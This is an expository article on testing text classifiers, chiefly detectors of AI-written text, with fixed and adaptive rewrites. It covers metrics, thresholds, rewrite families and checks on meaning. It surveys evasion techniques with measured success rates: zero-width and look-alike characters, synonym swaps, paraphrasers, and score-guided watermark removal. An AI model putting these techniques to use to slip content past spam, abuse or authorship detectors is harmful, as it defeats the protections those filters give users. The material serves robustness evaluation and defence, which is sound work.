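# Testing text classifiers with fixed and adaptive rewriting

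## Text classifiers and the two ways to test them with rewritten text

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, online platforms use them to find threats and abuse, and some schools and employers use them to look for text that a language model wrote. Other classifiers search for personal details in documents that an organisation plans to publish. Any of these can fail when someone puts the same content in other words. Testers look for such failures in two ways. They can run the classifier on texts rewritten in advance, or let an attacker revise each text in response to the classifier.

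### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers first give each text a numerical score, which is higher the more the text resembles the category the operator wants to find. They then flag every text that scores above a threshold. Texts in the category are target texts, and all others are harmless. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a target text that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more target texts but usually produces more false positives.

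The following counts are invented. They describe a classifier that has processed 200 target texts and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target texts | 140 | 60 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Harmless texts | 10 (false positives) | 990 | 1,000 |

At this threshold, the classifier flags 10 out of 1,000 harmless texts, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 1%. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The classifier's TPR at 1% FPR is therefore 70%.

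To find such a threshold, testers score a large set of harmless texts and take the 99th percentile. *StealthRL* (2026), which studies paraphrasing attacks on detectors of AI-written text, used 15,310 human texts to set its thresholds. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set thresholds for nine such detectors on half of their human texts and took all measurements on the other half, since a threshold can fit only the texts used to set it. On the second half, the detectors flagged 1.1% of human texts in one collection and 0.9% in the other, close to the intended 1%.

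A second common measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random target text higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every target text scores higher than every harmless text.

A classifier can rank texts well but still label them poorly if its threshold is in the wrong place. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a detector that separated human from AI text well in a new domain, but its scores had shifted so far that the default threshold of 0.5 was no longer suitable. Moving the threshold helps in that case, but it would have helped much less with a second detector in the same comparison, whose AUROC was only 0.806 because its scores for human and AI text overlapped.

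AUROC also covers the whole range of scores, whereas TPR at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless texts that score highest. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased AI-written texts, the AUROC of the detector Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 74% to 68%.

### One sentence in four versions

Consider a classifier that flags text disclosing a person's illness.

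| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | My neighbour has diabetes. |
| Character change | My neighbour has d1abetes. |
| Paraphrase | The person next door is diabetic. |
| Indirect phrasing | My neighbour injects insulin before every meal. |

A character change alters the symbols in a sentence but leaves it readable. Some character changes are invisible on the page, such as inserting a zero-width character between two letters or replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а". A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the content. Indirect phrasing lets a reader infer a fact that the text doesn't state. For example, the last sentence doesn't name the neighbour's illness, but most readers will work out what it is.

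A defender can undo some changes to a text but not others. In Shill and Nandi's experiments, zero-width characters reduced one trained classifier's detection rate to zero, and a cleaning step that removed them restored every detector to its earlier performance. Swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms cut Binoculars' true positive rate from 74% to 30%. No cleaning step could reverse that, because the new text contains no record of the original words.

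A rewrite is valid if it still deserves the label of the original text. The character change and the paraphrase clearly do. Whether the insulin sentence is valid depends on the rule behind the labels. Letting it through is correct if the classifier should flag only text that names an illness, but it is a false negative if the classifier should flag any text from which a reader could learn of the illness. Testers need to settle the rule before they count errors.

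### Who changes the text, and which error matters

Some authors want to evade detection. A spammer rewords an advertisement until it gets past the filter, or a student disguises an essay that a language model wrote. In these cases, the false negative is the error that matters. Testers usually report it as an attack success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the attacker reaches a stated goal. The rate means little unless its denominator is stated. *StealthRL* defines the rate as 1 minus the TPR at 1% FPR, so the denominator is all AI-written texts. By that definition, the classifier in the table of counts has an attack success rate of 30% even on texts that no one has rewritten.

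A writer may alter text without trying to evade a detector, for example by using a grammar checker that rewords a paragraph or a word processor that adds invisible characters. The main concern is then false positives, which a test that rewrites only target texts cannot reveal. Shill and Nandi therefore applied the same changes to human texts, keeping thresholds that flagged about 1% of the unaltered versions. After they inserted zero-width characters, Binoculars flagged 62% of the human texts. A simpler detector, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the words, flagged 98%.

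When a language model edits a human's text, it can be unclear whether a detector errs by flagging the result or by missing it. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) asked four language models to rewrite 1,800 human texts without changing their meaning. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 30.8% of the rewrites and Binoculars flagged 15.1%. On texts that the same models had written from scratch, they flagged 91.2% and 93.5%. If a school wants to know whether a student did the thinking, each flag on a rewritten essay is a false accusation, and 30.8% is a high rate of them. But Fast-DetectGPT missed 69.2% of the cases if the school wants to know whether a machine chose the words. Perrone and Romano count the rewrites as target texts, but they warn against reading a detector's score as a judgement on authorship.

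A third kind of writer expresses something indirectly without trying to evade a classifier. For example, someone mentions a neighbour's insulin in a letter because that is what they saw, and a tool that should remove health details before publication leaves it in. This is again a false negative, and it harms the neighbour. Tools often miss quasi-identifiers (details that identify a person only in combination with others) in the same way.

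These situations call for different tests. The letter writer and the user of a grammar checker do not see the classifier's response and do not try again. Rewrites collected in advance can represent these two fairly if the rewrites resemble what such people write. The evader, however, has a reason to keep trying.

### An average or a search

A static test runs a classifier on rewrites produced without using its responses. In an adaptive test, an attacker uses knowledge of the classifier, or its responses, to choose the next rewrite. The distinction comes largely from research on image classifiers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, applied the word "adaptive" in 2020 to attacks designed for one particular defence.

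The difference is easier to see in notation. Take *n* target texts, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *k* fixed rewriters, each of which turns any text into one valid rewrite. Let *E*(*i*, *j*) equal 1 if the classifier misses the version of text *i* that rewriter *j* produced, and 0 if it flags that version. A tester can summarise the results in three ways:

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}E(i,j)$$

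$$\text{best single rewriter}=\max_{j}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(i,j)$$

$$\text{best rewriter for each text}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}E(i,j)$$

A static test usually gives the first measure, the average over the rewriters. The third measure describes an attacker who picks the most successful rewriter for each text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines counterparts of all three measures for attacks on language models and derives their order. The average cannot exceed the result for the best single rewriter, because no average exceeds its largest member. The result for the best single rewriter cannot exceed the third measure, because an attacker who chooses separately for each text could always choose the same rewriter.

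Worst-case robustness drops the fixed menu. It is the share of target texts that the classifier catches under every valid rewrite allowed by the test. If *V*(*x*) is the set of those rewrites, *s* is the score and *t* is the threshold, then

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in V(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[\,s(x')>t\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the classifier flags the rewrite and 0 when it does not, so a single unflagged rewrite removes a text from the count.

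Nobody can try every valid rewrite of a paragraph, so an attack can fail even when a successful rewrite exists. The share of texts a classifier still gets right under attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) obtained both bounds for classifiers that judge whether a film review is favourable. The best model was right on 75.0% of reviews under attack, with a guarantee for 74.2%, so its worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures. Adding altered reviews to the training data instead produced a model that scored 35.2% under attack, with a guarantee for almost none of the reviews, so its worst-case accuracy could be almost anywhere below 35.2%. The guarantees apply to word substitutions, which a program can list in advance, unlike free paraphrases.

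The search must also be limited to valid rewrites. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that plain paraphrasing evaded a detector on only 3.0% of texts while meeting the study's requirement for preserving meaning. A paraphraser trained only for evasion succeeded on 89.5% but did not meet that requirement. The 89.5% figure overstates the detector's weakness because it includes texts whose meaning changed.

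An adaptive attacker with poor tools can do worse than a fixed rewrite. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a program that swapped words one at a time, using the detector's score as a guide. The program found no worthwhile swap in 49 of 50 texts. Replacing letters with look-alikes, without any feedback, evaded detection on 41% of samples.

### What the attacker can see

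Attackers differ in their access to the classifier. There are four main levels:

- **None.** The attacker cannot consult the classifier. A rewrite made against another classifier may still work, and this is known as transfer.
- **Decisions only.** The attacker learns whether the classifier flags a text.
- **Scores.** The attacker also learns whether a rewrite that failed came closer to the threshold than the one before it.
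- **The model itself.** The attacker can inspect the classifier's internal workings and calculate which changes would lower the score most.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" if the attacker has little or none, and "gray-box" if the attacker's knowledge is in between. Black-box attackers may receive the classifier's decisions or scores. For these attackers, the query budget also matters, which is the number of times they may query the classifier for one text. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

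An attacker can also know how a system works without being able to query it. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) examines classifiers with an added check that raises an alarm based on the classifier's confidence. One of its attackers consults no model but is still adaptive, because it knows about the check and writes text that claims certainty.

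Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much different levels of access to a detector help an attacker remove watermarks. Watermarks are statistical traces that a language model leaves in its choice of words so that a detector can recognise the text later. An attacker without access paraphrased each text once and removed one type of watermark from 70.4% of texts. An attacker who saw only the detector's decisions tried increasingly random paraphrases and kept the first that the detector did not flag, which raised the figure to 81.4%. An attacker who saw a score for every word or word fragment could steer the rewriting away from the watermark and succeeded on 99.9% of texts.

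The pattern changed when the attacker could replace only 10% of the words. The success rate was then 1.5% without access, 1.6% with decisions and 72.2% with detailed scores. This attacker could use the yes-or-no decisions to tell when to stop, but not to choose which words to change. Hiding the detailed scores may not protect a detector that still reports one overall score, because an attacker can estimate a word's contribution by comparing the overall score with and without that word.

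### Five rewriters and a hundred texts

Suppose a tester runs five fixed rewriters on the same 100 target texts, and each rewriter evades detection on 10 of them. The 500 rewrites contain 50 successes, so the average success rate is 10%. The best single rewriter also scores 10%.

An attacker who tries all five rewriters on every text and keeps the best result evades detection on between 10 and 50 of the 100 texts. The number is 10 if all five rewriters succeed on the same texts, and 50 if no two succeed on the same text. If the rewriters succeed independently of one another, the expected number is about 41, because the chance that all five fail on a given text is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

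The attacker needs only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and up to five queries per text. Scores would not help here, because decisions are enough to find a rewriter that works from a fixed set. Without any access to the classifier, the attacker has to choose one rewriter for each text blindly and can expect 10 successes.

If the records show the outcome for every text and every rewriter, the tester can work out the attacker's result without running anything new, by counting the texts with at least one success. Published averages usually do not allow this. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* gives evasion rates of 6% for simplified text, 2% for text translated through other languages and back, and 41% for look-alike letters, but does not say how far the successes overlap. The average of the three is about 16%. If all three rewrites had been applied to the same texts,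 an attacker who could choose any of the three for each text would have succeeded on between 41% and 49% of the texts.

The maximum of 50 texts in the five-rewriter example applies only to those five rewriters. An attacker who studies the classifier's responses and writes a sixth version may get past the classifier.

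## Building a fixed set of rewrites

In the example, the five rewriters were already chosen. In a real static test, the tester has to choose them, and that choice largely determines the result. The tester picks the source texts, decides which kinds of rewrite to include and how far each should go, and sets the threshold, without looking at how the classifier responds to the rewrites. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from detectors of AI-written text, so the target texts below are machine-written and the harmless ones are human-written.

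### Source texts from both classes

Two public collections supply much of this evidence. For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gathered about 2,000 human texts in each of eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry. They asked 11 language models to write a counterpart to each text from its title alone, then altered the results in 11 ways, producing more than six million texts. For *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) used four language models and 11,200 human texts from four domains. These human texts all predate ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to include machine-written text.

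Varying the source texts can matter more than varying the rewrites. When Shill and Nandi scored unaltered texts from RAID, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's output from human text perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. On text from MPT, an open model, its AUROC fell as low as 0.430, worse than chance. That gap is about three times the largest drop any rewrite caused for Binoculars. A tester who takes all the machine texts from one easy generator could report that a detector is robust without testing it on hard texts.

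Length needs similar care. Shill and Nandi cut both human and AI-written texts to 50 words and ran them through RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser. At an unchanged threshold, RADAR's true positive rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts.

The labels in a ready-made collection are also worth checking. Shill and Nandi found that in two of DetectRL's prepared subsets, about a third of the records labelled human contain machine text. They sampled instead from the original records, which pair each human text with a machine text and include altered versions of both.

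### Five families of rewrite

| Family | What it changes | What usually stays |
|---|---|---|
| Character changes | Letters, spacing or invisible symbols | The words, as a reader sees them |
| Synonym substitution | Individual words | Sentence structure and word order |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Wording and grammar, with little control over how much | The content and the order of sentences |
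| Dedicated paraphraser | Wording and sometimes order, by an amount the user requests | The content |
| Language-model rewriting | Whatever the instruction allows, from a light polish to a new structure | Whatever the instruction protects |

Even a simple type of rewrite, such as replacing words with synonyms, requires design choices. Dugan and colleagues hide one word at a time and take the 20 words that the language model BERT ranks as most likely to fill the gap. Their program discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word or too distant from it in meaning, then makes the most probable of the remaining swaps. They wrote their own program because an existing one produced substitutes that a reader could easily spot.

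The measured size of a change depends on what the tester counts. Shill and Nandi scored each rewrite by its overlap with the original in three-character sequences. Zero-width insertion scored 0.000, although the page looks the same, while synonym substitution scored 0.689 and paraphrasing 0.504. Synonym substitution changed 21% of word positions, and paraphrasing changed 96%.

Detectors respond differently to the families. On DetectRL's texts, back-translation cut Binoculars' TPR at 1% FPR from 73% to 9%. Polishing by a language model cut it only to 60%, and a dedicated paraphraser raised it to 78%. RADAR caught about as many texts after back-translation as before. Ranking the families once and testing only the one that looked strongest would therefore be a mistake.

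### Setting the strength

Most rewriting programs have a strength setting, but it may not show how much of a text they change. In RAID, the setting is the share of possible changes that the program makes. British spelling is set to 100%, yet it altered only 0.7% of word positions in Shill and Nandi's sample because few words have a British variant. The program that replaces digits left 47% of texts unchanged. An unchanged text cannot evade a detector that caught the original, so these texts make the rewrite look weaker than it is. Testers should measure how much each text changed and report how many did not change at all.

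DIPPER, a dedicated paraphraser, has two settings for strength. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained it on novels that had more than one English translation, since two translators of the same passage produce two wordings of the same content. They prepared each training example in four steps:

1. Match the sentences of one translation to those of the other.
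2. Take a run of sentences from the first translation and shuffle the matching sentences from the second.
3. Calculate how far the two passages differ in vocabulary and in word order.
4. Train the model to turn the shuffled passage into the first translation, given those two numbers and the surrounding text.

Krishna and colleagues calculate the first number, lexical diversity (L), from the overlap in words between the passages. They calculate the second, order diversity (O), from a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the positions of the words that both passages contain. Each takes a value from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. At L20, the model should change roughly a fifth of the words, and at O0 it should keep the order. The user writes both numbers in front of the text. The model has learned to follow them, but its output may not match them exactly, so the tester still has to measure it.

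Krishna and colleagues ran DIPPER at several strengths on text from the language model GPT2-XL. They fixed each detector's false positive rate at 1%. The last column gives the share of paraphrases that scored close enough in meaning to the original on an automatic measure.

| Setting | Watermark detector | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | Close in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 100.0% | 70.3% | 21.6% | – |
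| L20 | 97.1% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 99.2% |
| L40 | 85.8% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 98.4% |
| L60 | 68.9% | 8.7% | 13.3% | 96.9% |
| L60, O60 | 57.2% | 4.6% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

A test at L20 alone would have suggested that paraphrasing hardly affects watermarks, but DetectGPT had already lost more than half its detections at that setting. Studies also use different settings. RAID uses L60 with O0, so its paraphrases correspond to the fourth row, not the last. A report that a tester used DIPPER is therefore incomplete without both the L and O values.

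When a language model does the rewriting, the prompt determines how heavily it rewrites. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) used one prompt that required a separate rewrite of each sentence and another that let the model merge, split and rearrange sentences. Both prompts told the model to preserve the facts, but testers need to check separately whether a rewriter does so.

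### Keeping one rewriter out of training

Developers often add rewritten texts to a detector's training data to make it more robust. If the test then uses the same rewriter, a high score may show only that the detector recognises that rewriter's style. A detector can learn this style because machine rewriting leaves traces. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that common ways of evading detection weaken standard detectors but do not remove the stylistic features of machine text. Developers can avoid misleading scores by keeping at least one rewriter out of training and using it only for testing.

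Zhao and colleagues did this in a study of texts that people and language models write together. Their detector sorts texts into four classes: human, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI, and fully AI-generated. They trained one version on unaltered texts only. For a second version, they added texts that DIPPER had rewritten once, and for a third, texts it had rewritten once or twice. The held-out rewriter was OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The table gives each version's accuracy on news articles, where GPT-4o did the original AI editing and writing.

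| Training data | Unaltered test texts | With one DIPPER pass | With one and two passes | GPT-5.1 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 98.1% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| Plus one pass | 98.6% | 94.8% | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Plus one and two passes | 96.4% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 87.2% |

Training on once-paraphrased texts prepared the detector almost fully for twice-paraphrased ones. Adding twice-paraphrased texts to the training data brought no further gain, even on a test set that contained such texts. The first version did worse on paraphrased texts than the two DIPPER columns suggest, because those test sets also include the unaltered texts. If each AI-involved text appears once in its original form and once per level of paraphrasing, the reported accuracies imply that this version labelled only about half of the once-paraphrased texts correctly.

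The held-out rewriter, GPT-5.1, was harder for all three versions. Training on DIPPER still helped a great deal against it on news articles. But on five-sentence stories that involved GPT-4o, one-pass training raised accuracy only from 63.2% to 65.2%, and on academic introductions it lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 63.3%. The academic set was the smallest, and this detector had also become worse on unaltered introductions, so the cause may be poor training rather than a failure specific to GPT-5.1. With Claude Sonnet 4 in place of GPT-4o, accuracy against the held-out rewriter rose in all three domains.

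An average over classes can hide complete failure on one of them. On GPT-5.1's rewrites of the GPT-4o news articles, the classifier version trained without paraphrases correctly identified none of the heavily rewritten texts. Its overall accuracy was still 62.1% because it did well on fully AI-generated articles.

Zhao and colleagues paraphrased the three AI-involved classes but not the human texts, which leaves an important gap in the experiment. DIPPER's style always indicated AI involvement in their training data, so the detector could have learned to rely on it. They found that DIPPER's output forms distinct clusters in the detector's internal representation of texts. The GPT-5.1 results show that the detector learned more than DIPPER's style, at least for news, but not how it would classify a human article that someone had paraphrased.

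A held-out rewriter from the same family may also be too easy a test. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on unaltered machine text and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It scored 95 out of 100 on paraphrased texts but 64 on texts with character and word changes. A classifier trained on the character and word changes instead scored 91 on paraphrases. Holding out only a second paraphraser would not reveal the first classifier's weakness on character and word changes.

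### Fixing the threshold and keeping records

The tester sets the threshold on unaltered human texts and then keeps it fixed. Shill and Nandi did not change Binoculars' threshold when they inserted zero-width characters, so the insertions must have caused the detector to flag more human texts.

The choice of human texts used to set the threshold also matters. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold separately for each domain, so that it would flag 5% of the human texts there. RADAR's threshold was 0.016 for recipes and 0.997 for film reviews. An operator who does not know the domain of incoming text cannot choose the matching threshold, and will probably see a different error rate from the one in the test.

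For every rewrite, the records should include:

- the source text, its class and domain, and the model that wrote it if it is machine text
- the rewriter, its version, all settings or the full prompt, and the number of passes
- the rewritten text itself and how much of it changed
- every detector's raw score, and the threshold in use

Saving the rewritten text matters because the language model or translation service that produced it may be withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew one of the models behind RAID about two months after Dugan and colleagues used it, so nobody can extend that part of the collection. Failed rewrites belong in the records too. One of the paraphrases in Shill and Nandi's sample was only an ellipsis, and they excluded it because one detector could not score it.

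### Rewriting the human texts too

Shill and Nandi's study shows most clearly why both human and machine texts need rewriting. They tested nine detectors, seven of which measure how predictable the words are to a language model: Binoculars, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, Lastde, and the simpler log-likelihood and log-rank. The other two, RADAR and a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, learned from labelled examples. Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human texts and 720 machine texts from each of RAID and DetectRL. RAID supplied 11 rewrites of every text. DetectRL supplied six, and Shill and Nandi added a seventh, zero-width insertion. This made 162 combinations of detector and rewrite.

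Let *H* be the unaltered human texts and *M* the unaltered machine texts. Let *H*ₐ and *M*ₐ be the same texts after rewrite *a*, and let *S* be the detector's score. The usual one-sided AUROC compares rewritten machine text with unaltered human text:

$$\text{AUROC}_1(a)=\text{AUROC}\big(S(H),\,S(M_a)\big)$$

The two-sided version compares rewritten machine text with rewritten human text:

$$\text{AUROC}_2(a)=\text{AUROC}\big(S(H_a),\,S(M_a)\big)$$

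These are the results for Binoculars on RAID:

| Rewrite | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 74% | 1% |
| DIPPER | 0.93 | 0.81 | 68% | 14% |
| Synonyms | 0.67 | 0.80 | 30% | 0% |
| Look-alike letters | 0.80 | 0.68 | 16% | 0% |
| Zero-width characters | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |

In the DIPPER row, the one-sided AUROC rises while the detector catches fewer machine texts. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 100 human texts have scores from 1 to 100, one at each whole number, and the detector flags any text that scores above 99, which includes one human text. Of ten machine texts, seven score 120 and three score 20.5, so the TPR is 70%. The seven score higher than every human text and the three score higher than 20% of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. After paraphrasing, six machine texts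 score 110 and four score 90.5. The TPR falls to 60%, but the four texts below the threshold now score higher than 90% of the human texts, so the AUROC rises to 0.96.

Paraphrasing had a similar effect on Binoculars. Shill and Nandi report that it made the scores of machine texts more uniform. This raised the AUROC but also pushed some texts below the strict threshold, the kind a school would need. The fall in TPR is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.9 percentage points. Detection did not fall at the looser threshold that Dugan and colleagues used, which allows 5% false positives. There, Binoculars caught 79.6% of unaltered machine texts and 80.3% of paraphrased ones.

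Across both collections, one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in 31 of them. Under two-sided scoring, no combination showed a significant gain and 93 showed a significant loss. The gains vanished because the rewrites had also raised the scores of human texts. Shill and Nandi measure these shifts in units of the original gap between the average human score and the average machine score. In one example, zero-width insertion raised human scores by 2.3 units and machine scores by 1.4. The machine average started one unit above the human average, so it ended 2.4 units above the unaltered human texts but only 0.1 above the altered ones. The log-likelihood detector's AUROC was likewise much higher one-sided (0.996) than two-sided (0.576).

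A detector that outperforms another on unaltered text can do worse on rewritten text. When Shill and Nandi gave Fast-DetectGPT a larger pair of language models, its AUROC on unaltered RAID texts rose from 0.828 to 0.854. But after zero-width insertion, the larger version flagged 99.9% of human texts, while the smaller version flagged 2%.

Two-sided scoring can give a higher AUROC than one-sided scoring. In the synonym row of the table, the AUROC is 0.67 one-sided and 0.80 two-sided, because swapping synonyms lowers the scores of human texts as well. The one-sided figure applies when only evaders swap synonyms, since the detector must then separate rewritten machine text from ordinary human text, and the two-sided figure applies when a popular writing tool alters everyone's text. Shill and Nandi conclude that the one-sided gains "are not real", which is right for changes that honest writers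 also make. A tester who does not know how common a change is among honest writers should report both numbers.

### Which rewrites a defender can undo

Operators can clean a text before scoring it, so a fixed set should be scored both with and without cleaning. Shill and Nandi's cleaning program deletes zero-width characters, replaces 47 kinds of look-alike character with the ordinary letter, and applies a standard Unicode conversion. It restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters to their exact original form, and the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. On texts with RAID's look-alike letters, cleaning brought the detectors back to between 86% and 104% of their normal detection rates. Collapsing repeated spaces into one was almost as effective against added spaces.

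Unicode publishes a list of 1,861 look-alikes of ordinary characters. Cleaning with the full list was no better than cleaning with the short table. It changed 15% of the unaltered RAID texts, compared with 3% for the short table, and four of the nine detectors then flagged more human texts than before.

Cleaning cannot reverse synonym substitution, which mainly hurt the detectors that measure predictability. Lastde's TPR dropped from 41% to 9%, while the RoBERTa classifier's dropped from 23% to 17%. Shill and Nandi explain that machine text consists largely of highly probable words, so replacing them with less likely ones removes the signal that detectors like Lastde use. A tester with limited resources should therefore put more effort into changing words than characters, provided the operator cleans the text.

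Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every incoming text before scoring it, hoping to remove an attacker's careful wording. They generated five paraphrases each of 100 human and 100 machine texts. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when the machine texts had already been through a paraphraser. The paraphraser's own style had covered the differences between human and machine text. The experiment was small, and its sample was easier than the main one, where Fast-DetectGPT started at about 0.83. Shill and Nandi also mention earlier work in which a model trained specifically to reverse paraphrasing raised AUROC by 22%, so their result is evidence against ordinary paraphrasing as a defence, but not against every method of undoing an attacker's paraphrasing.

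Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that compares content instead of style. The company that runs a language model stores everything the model writes, then searches that archive for text similar in content to the text being checked. With 15 million stored texts, the search found 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia, at a false positive rate of 1%. The method cannot detect text from a model whose outputs nobody has stored, such as one the attacker runs privately.

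### Signs of a poor static set

If a set has only one rewriter, the same detector can look excellent or useless depending on which rewriter it is. In Dugan and colleagues' tests, the commercial detector Originality caught 85.0% of unaltered machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. It caught 96.7% after DIPPER paraphrased the texts, but only 9.3% when the texts contained look-alike letters. An older detector, trained on text from the language model GPT-2, also caught more texts after paraphrasing. Dugan and colleagues suggest that DIPPER, which is built on a model from the same period as GPT-2, had made the texts more like that detector's training data.

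Rewriting only one class is just as misleading, whichever class it is. When Wu and colleagues made character and word changes to machine texts and compared them with unaltered human texts, the log-likelihood detector's AUROC was 0.36. When they changed the human texts instead, it was 0.995. Neither figure applies when both kinds of text contain such changes. Shill and Nandi tested that case on texts from the same collection and found AUROCs of 0.88 for character changes and 0.90 for word changes, close to the 0.91 for unaltered text.

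A third warning sign is a threshold that the tester refits for every rewrite. According to Shill and Nandi, the DetectRL benchmark does this, choosing for each condition the threshold that gives the largest difference between the true and false positive rates. Suppose a rewrite adds ten points to the score of every text, human or machine. The refitted threshold also rises by ten points, and the reported error rates stay the same. But an operator who keeps the original threshold would start flagging every human text that used to score less than ten points below it.

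## Checking that a rewrite keeps its meaning

A rewrite that gets past a classifier counts as an evasion only if it keeps the meaning of the original. Almost any set of rewrites will include some that don't, and a classifier that lets one of those through may be right. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from film reviews. An attack program replaced words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changed its label from favourable to unfavourable. The program turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and recorded a success, but the new sentence is unfavourable, so the classifier had labelled it correctly.

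### What has to survive

A toxic message must still be toxic after it is rewritten. If a rewriter turns "Only an idiot would vote for this" into "I would not vote for this", a moderation filter should let the rewrite through. To judge such cases, annotators need a definition, such as the one in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and somewhat likely to make the reader leave a discussion. They should also rate harm separately from evasiveness, as three annotators did for *Harder to Defend* (2026), because softening a message can help it get past a filter.

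A rewrite of a false claim must preserve that claim. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, studied verifiers, which are programs that compare claims with evidence and refute the false ones. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, but the evidence gave 2007. One language model changed the year to 2007 in its rewrite, and the verifier no longer refuted the claim. Another model kept 2010 but attributed the date to insider reports. Cen and colleagues accept the second rewrite because they require only that the original claim be recoverable from it, even if it adds other material. A stricter rule could reject that rewrite for reporting the claim instead of making it.

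A reader must still be able to infer the private fact from the rewrite, even if the rewrite uses none of the original words. By this standard, the sentence about the neighbour's insulin is a valid rewrite of "My neighbour has diabetes."

A rewrite can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning of a passage but can change its correct label. Labels for AI-written text raise the same problem because they depend on how the text was produced.

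### When editing changes who wrote the text

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of what detectors should detect. One definition they list, any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", would include a student's own essay after a language model had corrected the grammar.

Machine paraphrases of machine text are the easy case, because the text is still AI-written whichever machine counts as its author. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) sets out two positions on who that author is. In one, the original author keeps the credit because the ideas survive. In the other, the paraphraser becomes the author because it produced the new wording. The label is in doubt only if the classifier is supposed to name the particular model.

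Human editing of machine text is harder to classify. For *Triospect* (2026), five annotators each revised 50 AI-written texts and were told to change more than half of the content. Another annotator checked a tenth of the results for meaning and fluency. This check can show that a text still makes the same points, but not whether it still counts as AI-written. That depends on whether the label refers to who came up with the ideas or who chose the words.

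In the reverse case, a model polishes a human text, which many institutions allow. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two safeguards for producing such texts. The prompts told the model to preserve the content, and a length filter removed reviews that had grown to 1.25 times their original length.

Testers do not have to sort all these texts into two classes. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) uses four: human, AI-generated, human text polished by AI, and AI text altered to seem human. *SnapJudge* (2026) uses three, with polished text as a class of its own. *MixDetect* (2026) instead scores the degree of AI editing, and its score rises after more AI editing and falls when people edit AI-written text. Another detector, EditLens, also gives a score, and *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*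 (2026) treats values from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited text. But a tester who used such scores as labels would only be comparing one detector with another. It is better to label each text from the record of who edited it and how much changed, using a cut-off chosen before any detector runs.

### Word overlap, embeddings and entailment

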